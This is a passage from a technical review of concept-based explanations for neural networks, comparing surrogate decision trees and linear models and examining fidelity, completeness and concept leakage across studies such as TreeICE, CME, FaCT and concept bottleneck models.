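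They then tested whether people could predict the network's label from the explanations. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk saw either trees or linear explanations. Each tree node showed five sample pictures of a concept instead of its name, with branches marked "similar" and "not similar". The linear explanations listed each species' concepts and the weight of each concept. After three worked examples, participants saw six new photographs, each with an explanation covering four species, and chose the species they thought the network would predict.

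| Measure | Tree | Linear model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 74.7% | 62.8% | 0.02 |
| Confidence in the guesses | 3.9 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| Understanding | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.11 |
| Satisfaction | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.02 |
| Sufficient detail | 4.4 | 4.0 | 0.02 |
| Completeness | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.06 |
| Trust | 4.4 | 4.1 | 0.55 |

All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants rated their confidence in their guesses at 4 or 5 in 71.9% of cases with trees and 51.4% with linear explanations. Of the five ratings of the explanations themselves, only satisfaction and sufficient detail differed significantly. Mutahar and Miller expected trees to be faster to use, but the two groups took about the same time (p = 0.39). Mutahar and Miller suggest that linear explanations might take longer with more than four species.

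The difference in correct guesses is less than one photograph out of six. Its p-value comes from a one-tailed test, which checks only whether the tree does better, and a two-tailed test would bring it close to the usual limit of 0.05. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (66 to 83% for the tree and 54 to 71% for the linear model), which does not rule out a real difference. Based on the reported standard deviations, the tree's advantage could be anywhere from about 1 to 23 percentage points. The researchers excluded 32 of the 102 responses because they were incomplete or took less than ten minutes, which left 35 people in each group.

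### Easier to predict from, but less faithful

People predicted the network better from the tree than from the linear model, even though the tree matched the network less often. The fidelity figures come from a computer, which applies each explanation without mistakes. With 15 concepts and four species, a linear explanation can have up to 60 weights, and few people would multiply and add them all. Someone using the tree only has to compare the photograph with a few sets of pictures, and this ease of use may outweigh the tree's lower fidelity.

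Zhang and colleagues found a similar conflict when they compared factorisation methods. Principal component analysis, which allows negative values, gave the highest fidelity. But for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, participants matched a highlighted concept to the right set of examples in 37.8% of cases with principal component analysis, compared with 74.4% with factorisation without negative values.

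TreeICE's result may also be weak evidence of how well people understood the network. The network was right about 98% of the time within these small groups of species, so guessing its label was almost the same as identifying the bird. A tree with sample pictures works much like a field guide, so participants could have done well by recognising the species without learning anything about the network. Testing this would require photographs that the network gets wrong and a group of participants who see only pictures of each species.

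The higher confidence is a drawback when the explanation is wrong. Across all settings, the tree's label differed from the network's for about a fifth of images, although both methods did best with four species, the number used in the study. On those images, someone who follows the tree correctly will mispredict the network's label. A tree may therefore be better for giving people a rough idea of how a network separates a few classes, while an auditor looking for rare mistakes has more reason to prefer fidelity.

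### Choosing a robot's next step

Mutahar and Miller obtained the tree and the linear model in different ways. In *ConceptTree*, Wen, Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of model more fairly by fitting both to the outputs of the same concept detectors. Both models choose what a robot arm should do next, and separate controllers carry out the movement. Neither model imitates an existing network.

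To heat bread, for example, the robot has to open the microwave, put the bread in, close the door, switch the microwave on, open it again, move the bread to a plate and close the door. A ResNet-18 extracts features from a camera image, and 11 concept detectors for this task use those features to detect concepts such as "bread inside microwave" and "microwave door open". The other tasks use 14 to 21 concepts. The researchers trained the detectors on labels from a vision-language model, with an added loss for predicting the right action.

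They measured the completion rate, the share of a task's steps that a model chooses correctly before its first mistake. The tree had a maximum depth of seven, and both models also received the concept scores from the previous step:

| Task | Steps | Linear model | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing fruit and snacks | 9 | 100.0% | 94.9% |
| Heating bread | 7 | 79.7% | 84.6% |
| Preparing cola | 9 | 87.3% | 95.1% |
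| Brewing coffee | 11 | 18.2% | 37.1% |

The tree did better than the linear model on three of the four tasks, and on all four when the models had no information about the previous step. Having that information mattered more than the choice of model. Without information about the previous step, the tree's completion rate for heating bread fell to 35.7%, because an image of a closed microwave may not show whether the robot should switch it on or take the bread out.

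The coffee result is the least certain because it comes from only five test episodes and the tree's rate varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. In another experiment on this task, the tree reached 80.4% when it could have up to ten levels and the detectors' training gave more weight to predicting the right action. The choice between a tree and a linear model seems to matter less here than the tree's size and the quality of its inputs.

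### What to count

Wen and colleagues also argue that the tree is easier to interpret. They base this on counts of tests, concepts and weights, and did not run a study with people:

| Task | Tests on an average path | Tests in the whole tree | Non-zero weights per action | Non-zero weights in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit and snacks | 3.2 | 8.0 | 15.7 | 143.0 |
| Bread | 3.8 | 12.6 | 19.0 | 95.6 |
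| Cola | 4.1 | 17.6 | 17.3 | 119.2 |
| Coffee | 5.8 | 55.4 | 18.7 | 152.2 |

The tree gives a shorter explanation of a single decision. A path for heating bread has about four tests, while comparing just two possible actions in the linear model involves about 38 weights.

Their comparison of how many concepts each model uses is less fair. For the tree, they counted only the concepts on paths that test images followed, but for the linear model they counted every concept with a non-zero weight. They report 5.6 concepts for the tree and 11 for the linear model on the bread task, and 14.0 for the tree and 13.4 for the linear model on the coffee task. The linear model was also not very sparse. On the bread task, about 87% of its 110 possible weights (five actions × 11 concepts × two time steps) were non-zero. A stronger penalty would have given a shorter explanation, perhaps with lower performance.

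Wen and colleagues also tried to shorten it by keeping only the most important concepts and masking the rest. The linear model then needed seven concepts to recover its performance on fruit and snacks, about 12 on cola, nearly all 11 on bread and 15 on coffee. Refitting the model after each reduction might have allowed fewer.

Other ways of counting can favour the linear model. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) proposes measuring complexity by the number of nodes in a tree, including its leaves, and the number of input features in a linear model. The coffee tree then has a complexity of about 112 (55.4 tests plus 56.4 leaves), and the linear model has 42 (21 concepts at two time steps). But explaining why the model chose one of the eight coffee actions also requires the separate weights for each action, and with 152 weights in total, the tree looks simpler again. Published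 rankings of interpretability also differ, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) mentions criteria by Kruschel and colleagues under which decision trees ranked low.

The tree has a more practical advantage when someone is looking for the cause of a mistake. If it chooses the wrong action, Wen and colleagues look for the path to the right action that shares the most tests with the path taken. They first check the concept tested where the two paths separate. In one case the robot should have closed the microwave, but the tree chose to open it. The paths separated at "bread inside microwave", which had a score of 0.555, just below the threshold of 0.578. The bread was inside, and setting the score to 1 corrected the choice. A person can also correct a concept in a linear model, but many weighted scores contribute to each total, so which one to check is less obvious.

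The same case shows a weakness of thresholds. A difference of 0.023 sent the input down the wrong branch of the tree, whereas in a linear model it would have changed each total by only 0.023 times a weight. A threshold can also be far from 0.5. In the tree for fruit and snacks, one test counts the cabinet door as open if its score is above 0.29, so "cabinet door open" on a path can mean that the detector gave the door less than a 50% chance of being open.

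## Does the simple classifier match the network, and for the same reasons?

A surrogate can explain a network's label only if it gives the same label, so papers on surrogates usually report how closely the two match. But researchers use "fidelity" and related terms for at least three measurements:

- how often a surrogate's label matches the original network's label
- how often an extracted rule matches the concept model it came from
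- how often a simple classifier's label matches the true label

Fidelity, as defined earlier, means only agreement with the original network. Some concept models are themselves neural networks. Entropy-Net, for instance, computes labels from concepts, and its developers then extract a logical rule for each class. Suppose a hospital replaces its network with such a model, and both are 90% accurate. If they make their mistakes on different patients, they disagree on 20% of all patients. A rule that matches the new model on 99% of patients could then match the old network on only 79%.

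When a tree replaces a network's head, it produces the new model's predictions, so it matches that model on every input by definition. This perfect agreement gives no information about the original network.

Accuracy can even rise as agreement falls. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) builds small concept bottlenecks with the help of a black-box model, the teacher. Each round adds the concept that best accounts for the remaining difference between the teacher's outputs and the bottleneck's. The paper trains the final head on the true labels and reports its accuracy relative to the teacher's, not how often the two agree. In one test, the teacher was a language model not trained for the task, which was to sort sentences from medical abstracts by their role. Averaged over the classes, the teacher's accuracy was about 28%, while the bottleneck reached 43.8% with about 23 concepts.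 The bottleneck must therefore have disagreed with the teacher on at least 16% of the sentences in an average class.

### What 91% agreement leaves open

If two surrogates each agree with a network on 91 of 100 inputs, about the level of the tree that Chyung and colleagues printed, they could still disagree with each other on 18. This happens when the nine inputs on which one differs from the network don't overlap with the other's nine. The two surrogates could test different concepts and give conflicting accounts of the same network, and their fidelity would be no reason to prefer either.

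High fidelity also doesn't guarantee that a surrogate reproduces the network's mistakes. If a network is wrong on five of 100 inputs, a surrogate that always gives the true label has a fidelity of 95%. Someone who studied this surrogate to find out why the network fails would see a classifier that never does. In general, the surrogate reproduces at least as many mistakes as the network makes, minus the number of inputs on which the two differ:

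| Fidelity | Fewest of the five mistakes reproduced |
|---|---|
| 91% | 0 |
| 95% | 0 |
| 97% | 2 |
| 99% | 4 |

Measuring fidelity separately on the inputs that the network gets wrong would remove this uncertainty.

The same percentage is also easier to reach on some tasks than on others. If a network labels 90% of emails "legitimate" and the rest "fraud", a tree with a single leaf marked "legitimate" has a fidelity of 90% without testing anything. With 200 equally common bird species, a single leaf would match 0.5% of the labels. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

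κ = (F − E) / (1 − E)

F is the fidelity, and E is the agreement expected if the surrogate assigned its labels at random in their usual proportions. With four equally common classes, E is 0.25, and a fidelity of 0.91 gives κ = 0.66/0.75 = 0.88. For the emails, a surrogate that also labels 90% "legitimate" has E = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the same fidelity gives κ = 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. More classes lower E, but the concepts then have to distinguish between more classes, and TreeICE's fidelity was highest with only four species.

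Fidelity also depends on the test images. A network might separate cows from camels by their outlines, while its surrogate tests only for grass. In a collection where 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand, the two would agree on about 95% of the photographs. They would hardly ever agree on photographs of cows on beaches and camels in meadows. A fidelity figure therefore applies only to inputs like those used to measure it.

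### One method on shapes and birds

Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, extracted surrogates from networks whose tasks depended on their concepts in different ways. CME can read each concept from a different layer, whereas Chyung and colleagues read all their concepts from the same block of layers. For each concept, CME trains a detector on every layer, using a small set of images with concept labels, and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors. It then fits a decision tree or a logistic regression to predict the network's labels from the detected concepts.

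Two of the networks worked on dSprites, a collection of computer-generated images of simple shapes that vary in six properties, including shape, scale, rotation and position. One network had to name the shape and the other the combination of shape and scale. Since both were always right on the test images, the researchers knew which concepts each network had to have learned. The third network was an Inception v3 that identified 200 bird species, with the usual 112 attributes as concepts. The last column shows Net2Vec, an earlier way of training detectors that uses a single layer:

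| Task | Network's accuracy | Fidelity with CME | Fidelity with Net2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100.0% | 100.0% | 24.5% |
| Shape and scale | 100.0% | 99.3% | 38.3% |
| Bird species | 82.7% | 74.4% | 73.8% |

On the shapes, the networks and the concepts were the same for both methods, so the difference comes from how the researchers obtained the detectors. Net2Vec's low figures show that a surrogate can fail even when the network depends on exactly the listed concepts. The perfect score is also less informative than it looks, because the network never made a mistake. Its labels were the true labels, so the surrogate's fidelity equaled its accuracy, and a classifier that had learned the task without reference to the network would have scored just as well.

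In the bird experiment, Kazhdan and colleagues also compared the Inception network with a bottleneck model that Koh and colleagues had trained on the true labels, not on the network's outputs. The two agreed on 77.5% of the photographs, while the CME surrogate, which was fitted to imitate the network, agreed with it on 74.4%. The bottleneck had the advantage of concept labels for all its training images, whereas CME used 15 images per species. Still, the result shows how much two classifiers can agree simply because both are usually right. If a surrogate agrees with the network no more often than an independently trained classifier does, that agreement is not evidence that the surrogate captures anything specific to the network.

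Kazhdan and colleagues conclude from the low fidelity on birds that the network relies on information outside the 112 concepts. This is plausible, but faulty detectors could explain part of the low fidelity. CME's detectors got at least four attributes wrong on a quarter of the test photographs. When the researchers used the recorded attributes instead, a logistic regression identified 96.4% of the birds, and it still exceeded 96% with only the 32 most important attributes. The recorded attributes nearly determine the species, as in the interventions by Koh and colleagues, but the result still means that the surrogate's failures can't be due to the list of concepts alone.

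### How much a list of concepts leaves out

Completeness is meant to measure the list itself. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define it as

completeness = (A_concepts − A_random) / (A_network − A_random)

A_network is the network's accuracy and A_random is the accuracy of guessing. For A_concepts, concept scores are computed from the activations at one layer of the network. A fitted function g turns the scores back into activations, and the remaining layers turn these into a label. A_concepts is the best accuracy that any choice of g can achieve. A completeness of 1 means that A_concepts equals A_network, and 0 means that it is no better than guessing.

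They applied this to a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative with 90% accuracy. Four discovered concepts had a completeness of 0.97. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the accuracy from the concepts must have been about 50% + 0.97 × (90% − 50%) = 88.8%.

The completeness formula compares predicted labels with the true labels, not with the network's outputs. A classifier that is 88.8% accurate and a network that is 90% accurate could disagree on as many as 21% of the reviews. Keeping the network's later layers makes such disagreement less likely, but the score doesn't measure it. Moreira and colleagues replace the true labels with the network's outputs, so their version of completeness measures how well the concepts predict those outputs.

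A high completeness score also doesn't mean that a tree could do as well with the same concepts. In the experiments, g was a neural network with 500 hidden units. The method scored each of the four concepts on every stretch of ten words, so even if the stretches didn't overlap, a 200-word review would have 80 scores rather than four. Completeness measures how much information about the label these scores contain, and a simple classifier may be able to use only part of it.

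A low completeness score can also be misleading. Yeh and colleagues consider a label that depends on whether an odd number of concepts are present, when each concept is present half the time and independently of the others. A classifier that has all but one of the concepts can only guess the label, so completeness is 0. Adding the missing concept raises it to 1. The earlier rule about boxes with exactly one shoe is an example with two concepts, where knowing only whether the left shoe is present doesn't help predict the label, even though half of the rule concerns that shoe.

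### Randomly chosen concepts as a baseline

A surrogate can also reach high fidelity with meaningless concepts. A dense linear model can recover the original head from enough varied mixtures of the network's features, as with the 4,505 ImageNet concepts described earlier. Random mixtures work just as well. With fewer mixtures, the match is usually imperfect but can still be close, which is why Kumar and Ahuja recommend comparing against random concepts.

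In an experiment by Stammer and colleagues, *AnyBottle* used 145 concepts and was 0.4 points less accurate than its teacher, averaged over their image collections. When they picked concepts at random from the same sparse autoencoder, the bottleneck used 231 concepts and was 2.1 points less accurate. The random concepts were still patterns that the autoencoder had found in the activations, but the bottleneck could evidently come close to the teacher's accuracy without concepts chosen for relevance. Careful selection affected the number of concepts needed more than it affected accuracy.

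### Matching a fraud detector's scores

Two surrogates from Feedzai, a company that makes fraud detection software, imitate the black box's score instead of its label. *ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) defines fidelity as 1 minus the mean absolute difference between the surrogate's score and the black box's, both between 0 and 1. Fidelity can be high even when the labels disagree. If the black box scores every payment 0.51 and the surrogate scores every payment 0.49, fidelity is 98%, but with a threshold of 0.5 the two disagree on every label.

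They used private data on about 5.5 million purchases from an online retailer, 2% of which were fraudulent. For the surrogate, they kept only the purchases that an existing detection system had been least certain about, which most need explanation. The test set had 107,000 of these. Errors near the threshold are common in such a sample, so the average difference in scores is a particularly incomplete substitute for measuring how often the surrogate and the network assign the same label.

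ConceptDistil's score is a weighted average of concept scores. Its fidelity was 97.10% for a neural network and 91.43% for LightGBM, a model that adds up many decision trees. Surrogates without concepts reached 98.44% and 93.31%, so using concepts lowered fidelity by less than two points for both models.

The weights differ for every purchase because a second neural network computes them from the original data. If two concepts have scores of 0.9 and 0.2, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a fraud score of 0.76, while weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.27. Two purchases with identical concept scores can therefore get very different fraud scores, and the concepts don't explain the difference. When Bento and colleagues trained the concept detectors first and left them unchanged while fitting the weights, fidelity fell to 94.73% and 88.07%. Joint training had apparently adapted the detectors to the black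 box's scores as well as to their concepts.

Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *DiConStruct*, add a graph of how the concepts influence one another and the score. A suspicious delivery address might, for example, affect the score both directly and through another concept. They tested the method on the same purchases and on bird photographs, where the black box had to recognise warblers. They used the same definition of fidelity:

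| Surrogate | Warblers | Fraud (neural network) |
|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 96.3% | 97.9% |
| Concept bottleneck | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| DiConStruct, fixed weights | 94.3% | 96.6% |
| DiConStruct, varying weights | 98.8% | 99.3% |

Warblers make up 12.63% of the birds. If the black box scored every warbler 1 and every other bird 0, a surrogate that always output 0 would have a fidelity of 87.4%. This is a better baseline than zero for judging the figures on warblers.

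DiConStruct did better than a surrogate without concepts only when its weights could vary. Moreira and colleagues explain that this is because the weights are calculated using the black box's score as an input. Suppose a single concept has the value 2 on the scale on which the model adds up contributions. If the black box's score is 3 on this scale, a weight of 1.5 reproduces it, and if the score is −1, a weight of −0.5 does. This would work even if the concept had nothing to do with fraud, so the near-perfect fidelity is weak evidence that the concepts account for the score. DiConStruct also identified the bird concepts correctly only about 75% of the time, with a threshold of 0.5.

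DiConStruct also answers what-if questions, such as how likely the black box would be to flag a purchase if the device were not suspicious. It sets the concept to "absent" in the surrogate and recalculates the surrogate's score. It does not rerun the black box, so the answer is a prediction about the black box that still needs testing.

### Present in the activations but unused

A concept detector can find information that the network ignores. Take an invented network with two activations, one for wheels and one for red paint, each 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent. Its head computes

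car score = 2 × wheels + 0 × red paint

and gives the label "car" if the score is above 1. A linear probe can read red paint perfectly from the second activation, although paint has no effect on the label. If wheels and red paint occur together or are both absent in 95% of the test photographs, a surrogate tree that tests only for red paint has a fidelity of 95%.

To find out whether the network uses a concept, one has to change the concept and see whether the network's output changes as the tree predicts:

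1. Choose an input and note the labels from the tree and the network.
2. Change the activations along the concept's direction until the detector gives the opposite answer.
3. Run the network's remaining layers on the changed activations.
4. Compare the new label with the one that the tree gives when the same concept changes.

The tree and the network both label a red car "car". Changing the paint activation from 1 to 0 makes the tree stop predicting "car" but leaves the network's score at 2. The test reveals this disagreement in a tree that looked accurate on ordinary photographs. In the LORE experiments on tabular data, researchers found a similar drop in agreement when they changed the inputs themselves.

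The test works only if it changes the intended concept alone. When activations move by an amount t along a direction v, a linear head with weights w changes its score by t × (w · v). The head here gives red paint no weight, so moving along the paint direction (0, 1) leaves the score unchanged. But a probe trained on photographs in which red paint and wheels usually occur together might learn the direction (0.5, 1) instead. Moving the activations by −1 along that direction also halves the wheel activation and lowers the car score by 1, so the network would appear to use red paint even though it doesn't. Large changes can also produce activations that no real photograph would, and the network's response to these may reveal little about its normal behaviour.

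Small changes avoid this problem. Kim and colleagues measure how the class score responds to a tiny step in the concept's direction. But Yeh and colleagues point out that this kind of measure can miss concepts that matter only in combination. In the shoe example, a left shoe makes the label more likely if there is no right shoe and less likely if there is one, so its average effect can be zero.

In text, one can change the input directly. Yeh and colleagues added five phrases typical of one concept to the end of each film review and ran the network again. The average score, where higher means more positive, was 0.516 before the change:

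| Concept behind the added phrases | Average score | Importance for completeness |
|---|---|---|
| direct criticism, such as "awful" | 0.103 | 0.280 |
| milder negative wording | 0.364 | 0.306 |
| comments on the plot | 0.594 | 0.174 |
| strong praise, such as "excellent" | 0.678 | 0.141 |

All four concepts shifted the score in the expected direction, so the network does respond to these kinds of phrases. But the size of the effect didn't match the concepts' importance, which Yeh and colleagues calculated from each concept's contribution to completeness. Milder negative wording was the most important by that measure, yet direct criticism lowered the score almost three times as much. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the milder concept helps identify weakly negative reviews that direct criticism would miss. A surrogate fitted to labels estimates only how useful a concept is for predicting those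 labels, not how much it affects the network.

### Concepts inside the network's own calculation

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) make the network calculate with the concepts, which avoids the question of whether it uses them. They insert a sparse autoencoder between two layers of a trained image network and pass only its reconstruction to the later layers, so whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct can't affect the label. In ICE, by contrast, the linear explanation leaves out a part of the activations that still influences the original network.

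The later layers are not linear, but their design makes it possible to divide each class score exactly among the concepts. They belong to a family called B-cos networks. A unit in such a network multiplies an ordinary weighted sum by a factor that depends on how well the input lines up with the weights:

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B − 1)

Here w has length 1, x is the input, and B is a fixed number. Take B = 2, the weights 0.6 and 0.8, and the inputs 4 and 3. The weighted sum is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is 4.608. One gets the same result by multiplying both weights by 0.96 first:

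0.576 × 4 + 0.768 × 3 = 2.304 + 2.304 = 4.608

Each input contributes exactly half of the output. The same calculation works through many layers, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues can state that a concept for yellow contributes 4.3% of one photograph's "school bus" score. But the weights apply only to that photograph, because another image has different cosines. FaCT therefore gives an exact account of each decision but no fixed set of weights that a person could read in advance.

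An input's exact contribution can also differ from its causal effect. If the first input in the example falls from 4 to 0, the weighted sum becomes 2.4, the cosine 0.8 and the output 1.92. The output falls by 2.688, more than the 2.304 the input had contributed, because removing the input also changes the weight on the other one.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore checked the contributions by deleting concepts one at a time, starting with those that contributed most, and recording how fast the class score and accuracy fell. They repeated this with rankings from other importance measures, including one that CRAFT uses. The class score and accuracy both fell faster with FaCT's own contributions, so FaCT's ranking identified the influential concepts better. At one of the earlier layers, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions, which they traced to a small set of concepts that contribute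 to every decision. FaCT's ranking still did better when they excluded these concepts from deletion.

This is stronger evidence that the model uses the concepts than fidelity is, because it comes from changing the model that makes the decision. It supports the ranking of the concepts, but not their names or any rule about how they combine. The model is also large, since its autoencoders have 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, with up to 32 active at each position in the image.

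The contributions can help explain a mistake. When the model labelled a basketball photograph "volleyball", concepts for a ball, jerseys and bare limbs added to the scores of both sports, while one other concept contributed only to "volleyball" and another only to "basketball". However, this explanation applies to the new model, FaCT, and not necessarily to the B-cos networks it started from. FaCT's accuracy on ImageNet was less than 3% below theirs, but similar accuracy doesn't guarantee the same labels or the same reasons.

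### Summaries of predictions or the decision itself

Surrogates have the practical advantage of leaving the original network unchanged. In experiments by Moreira and colleagues, replacing the network with a concept bottleneck reduced performance. When 5% of legitimate cases were wrongly flagged, the network detected 63.4% of the fraud and the bottleneck 47.5%. For warblers, the figures were 79.1% and 67.3%. A surrogate avoids this loss and can still give an analyst a compact summary of which concepts go with which predictions.

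Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, accepts that such summaries can be useful but objects to calling them explanations. She argues that if a surrogate is right 90% of the time, people who don't know which 10% of cases it gets wrong can trust neither the surrogate nor the black box. If it matched the black box perfectly, the black box would be unnecessary. The CME surrogate for shapes comes close to this, as it agreed with its network on every test image. Anyone who needed only the labels could use the surrogate and discard the network's head.

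Rudin's second argument is that a surrogate can match a model's predictions while using different inputs. COMPAS is a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race had an effect even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS is probably not linear in age and criminal history. Because race and age are correlated, a linear model could then attribute to race an effect that comes from a curved relationship with age. COMPAS might not depend on race beyond such correlations, though its formula is secret and she does not claim to know. Similarly, the surrogate tree that tests for red paint attributes to the paint an effect that comes from wheels.

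For high-stakes decisions, she recommends models that are interpretable from the start. A surrogate adds a second model that can be wrong, so anyone looking for the cause of an error has to check both. She also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate. She reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict new arrests as well as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information.

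Her evidence is strongest for data like this, where the inputs already have clear meanings. She is more cautious about images, where she says that some forms of interpretability are possible without losing accuracy. The fraud results are a partial counterexample, because purchase records are also structured data and the bottleneck did much worse than the black box. But those results cover only one company's private data and one type of interpretable model, whose concept labels mostly came from other models. A different interpretable model might have come closer to the black box's performance.

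Schwartz and colleagues argue that surrogates can't guarantee sufficient explanations. An explanation is sufficient if any two inputs that share it get the same prediction. A path in a surrogate tree isn't sufficient if the network gives different labels to two inputs that follow it, and the user can't tell from the path whether this happens. If the tree makes the decisions, its paths are sufficient for every input it labels itself. This is a strong reason for a doctor or judge who has to act on a single prediction to prefer such a tree, if it is accurate enough. An outside auditor usually can't replace the network and has to use a surrogate, but can test the surrogate's paths on the network, as with the long hair in the nurse example.

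## Can concept scores carry information that their names do not mention?

Even when a tree makes the decisions itself, the tests on its paths may not mean what their names suggest. Soft scores can carry information beyond the named concepts, which is called leakage, so a head can be accurate for reasons that are missing from its explanations.

### A cut through twenty woodpeckers

In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) describe a tree that could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers using its hard concepts. The soft score for "solid breast pattern" did separate them, since it was usually below 0.7 for red-bellied and above 0.7 for red-headed ones.

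An invented example shows how much such a cut can gain. Take ten birds of each species, and suppose that all 20 have scores above 0.5, so the hard concept "solid breast" is "yes" for every bird. The hard concept can't separate the species, and the entropy of the labels is 1 bit. A cut at 0.7 divides the birds like this:

| Score | Red-bellied | Red-headed |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.7 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.7 or above | 1 | 8 |

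The entropies of the two groups, their weighted average and the information gain are

H(below) = −(9/11) log₂ (9/11) − (2/11) log₂ (2/11) = 0.684

H(above) = −(1/9) log₂ (1/9) − (8/9) log₂ (8/9) = 0.503

(11/20) × 0.684 + (9/20) × 0.503 = 0.603

1 − 0.603 = 0.397 bits

Ragkousis and Parbhoo define leakage as the information that soft concepts give about the label y when the hard concepts are already known:

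I(y; soft | hard) = H(y | hard) − H(y | hard, soft)

H(y | hard) is the uncertainty about the label that remains when the hard concepts are known, which is 1 bit here. The other term is the uncertainty that remains when the soft scores are also known. A single cut uses only part of the information in the scores, so further cuts could gain more than 0.397 bits. In a sample this small, however, enough cuts would isolate every bird and gain the full bit even if the scores were random. Measuring leakage therefore requires large groups or new data.

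### When a score expresses real doubt

Some of the 0.397 bits may be legitimate. Ragkousis and Parbhoo noticed in photographs that the red-headed woodpecker's breast is plain white, while the red-bellied woodpecker's often has orange dots. A person might hesitate to call a dotted breast "solid", and a score of 0.6 would reflect that hesitation. If the detector instead lowered the score because of the pattern on the bird's back, the score would carry information unrelated to the breast, but the information gain would be the same.

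Lockhart and colleagues tried to keep the doubt and remove the rest. They used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a detector many times on the same input and switches off a different random set of its units each time. They turned the output of each run into a yes or no and averaged the answers, so a concept that comes out as "yes" in 60% of runs gets a score of 0.6. They compared these averages with ordinary hard and soft concepts on artificial data with two possible labels:

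| Task | Hard | Averaged yes or no | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept easy to detect but unrelated to the label | 49.5% | 49.7% | 85.6% |
| Concept impossible to determine for one of the labels | 51.9% | 95.2% | 99.7% |

In the first task there was no doubt about the concept, so the soft scores' accuracy came from leakage. In the second, doubt about the concept helped predict the label, and the averaged yes-or-no answers were almost as accurate as the soft scores. Averaging the raw probabilities instead did not remove the leakage, since accuracy on the first task was still 83.7%.

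### Odd and even digits

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur even when the concepts are never present in the data. They removed every 4 and 5 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and trained detectors for "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct answer was always no. They then trained a head to predict from the two soft scores whether a digit was odd or even. A head given the true concept values could only guess, which gives 50% accuracy, but this one was right on 69% of test images.

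Lockhart and colleagues repeated the experiment with 3 and 4 as the missing digits. Accuracy was 67.3% with soft scores, 50.5% with hard concepts and 50.2% with averaged yes-or-no answers, so uncertainty about the concepts does not seem to explain the higher accuracy with soft scores.

A detector's score can carry information that its name does not mention because it depends on how far an image is from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and images that all count as "no" can be at different distances. If most 7s scored 0.02 for "is a 4" and most 6s scored 0.001, a classifier using that score could separate them although neither digit looks like a 4. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary. Position along that direction alone predicted with 86% accuracy whether a digit was odd or even.

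The researchers trained the detectors before the head, so the detectors could not have adapted to the labels. Sequential training therefore does not prevent leakage. The amount of leakage depends on technical choices, such as whether the scores are bounded. On an artificial task where the true concepts allowed 74.5% accuracy, a sequential model reached 95.9% with unbounded scores and 89.5% when a sigmoid function limited them to the range from 0 to 1. Both versions used the same concepts and task, so accuracy close to an ordinary network's (99.3% here) does not show that the concepts are relevant.

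Even concepts without any meaning can support a fairly accurate head. Mahinpei and colleagues divided images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 by random flat boundaries and used "on this side of the boundary" as concepts. These are the average accuracies for predicting odd or even:

| Random concepts | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

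A network that used the pixels directly reached 99%. Soft scores always did better than hard ones, but hard concepts also reached 78%, and nobody could say what those concepts stand for. By Ragkousis and Parbhoo's definition, a model with only hard concepts has no leakage, because the definition measures what soft scores add to hard concepts. It doesn't cover hard concepts with the wrong name.

Under joint training, concept scores carry more information that their names do not mention when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another artificial task, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent properties were present, and the model had concepts for only two of them. A classifier given only the true values of those two cannot exceed 75% accuracy. The label is certain when the two agree, which happens half the time, and otherwise depends entirely on the third. Jointly trained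 models with a small enough weight on concept errors were more than 90% accurate, so the two scores must also have carried information about the missing property. Adding an unlabelled unit to the bottleneck did not prevent this, because the unit did not reliably learn to represent the missing property.

Mahinpei and colleagues still consider soft scores useful as a diagnostic. If a head does much better with soft scores than with hard concepts, the listed concepts may be irrelevant to the task, or an expert may need to divide a broad concept into more specific ones.

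### One concept doing the work of ten

Earlier the same year, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, had found leakage in the models of Koh and colleagues. They trained bottleneck models to grade arthritis from X-rays using only one of the ten concepts at a time, and compared them with a head that received the true value of the same concept. The middle column averages the errors over the ten concepts:

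| Model | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.69 | 0.16 |

A jointly trained model did nearly as well with one concept as with ten. With only the tenth concept, its error was 0.44, compared with 0.80 when the grade was predicted from that concept's true value. The single score had evidently become an estimate of the grade. With independent training, the errors were close to those for the true values, probably because the head could not learn to use any other information in the scores. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that makes concept bottlenecks work as intended.

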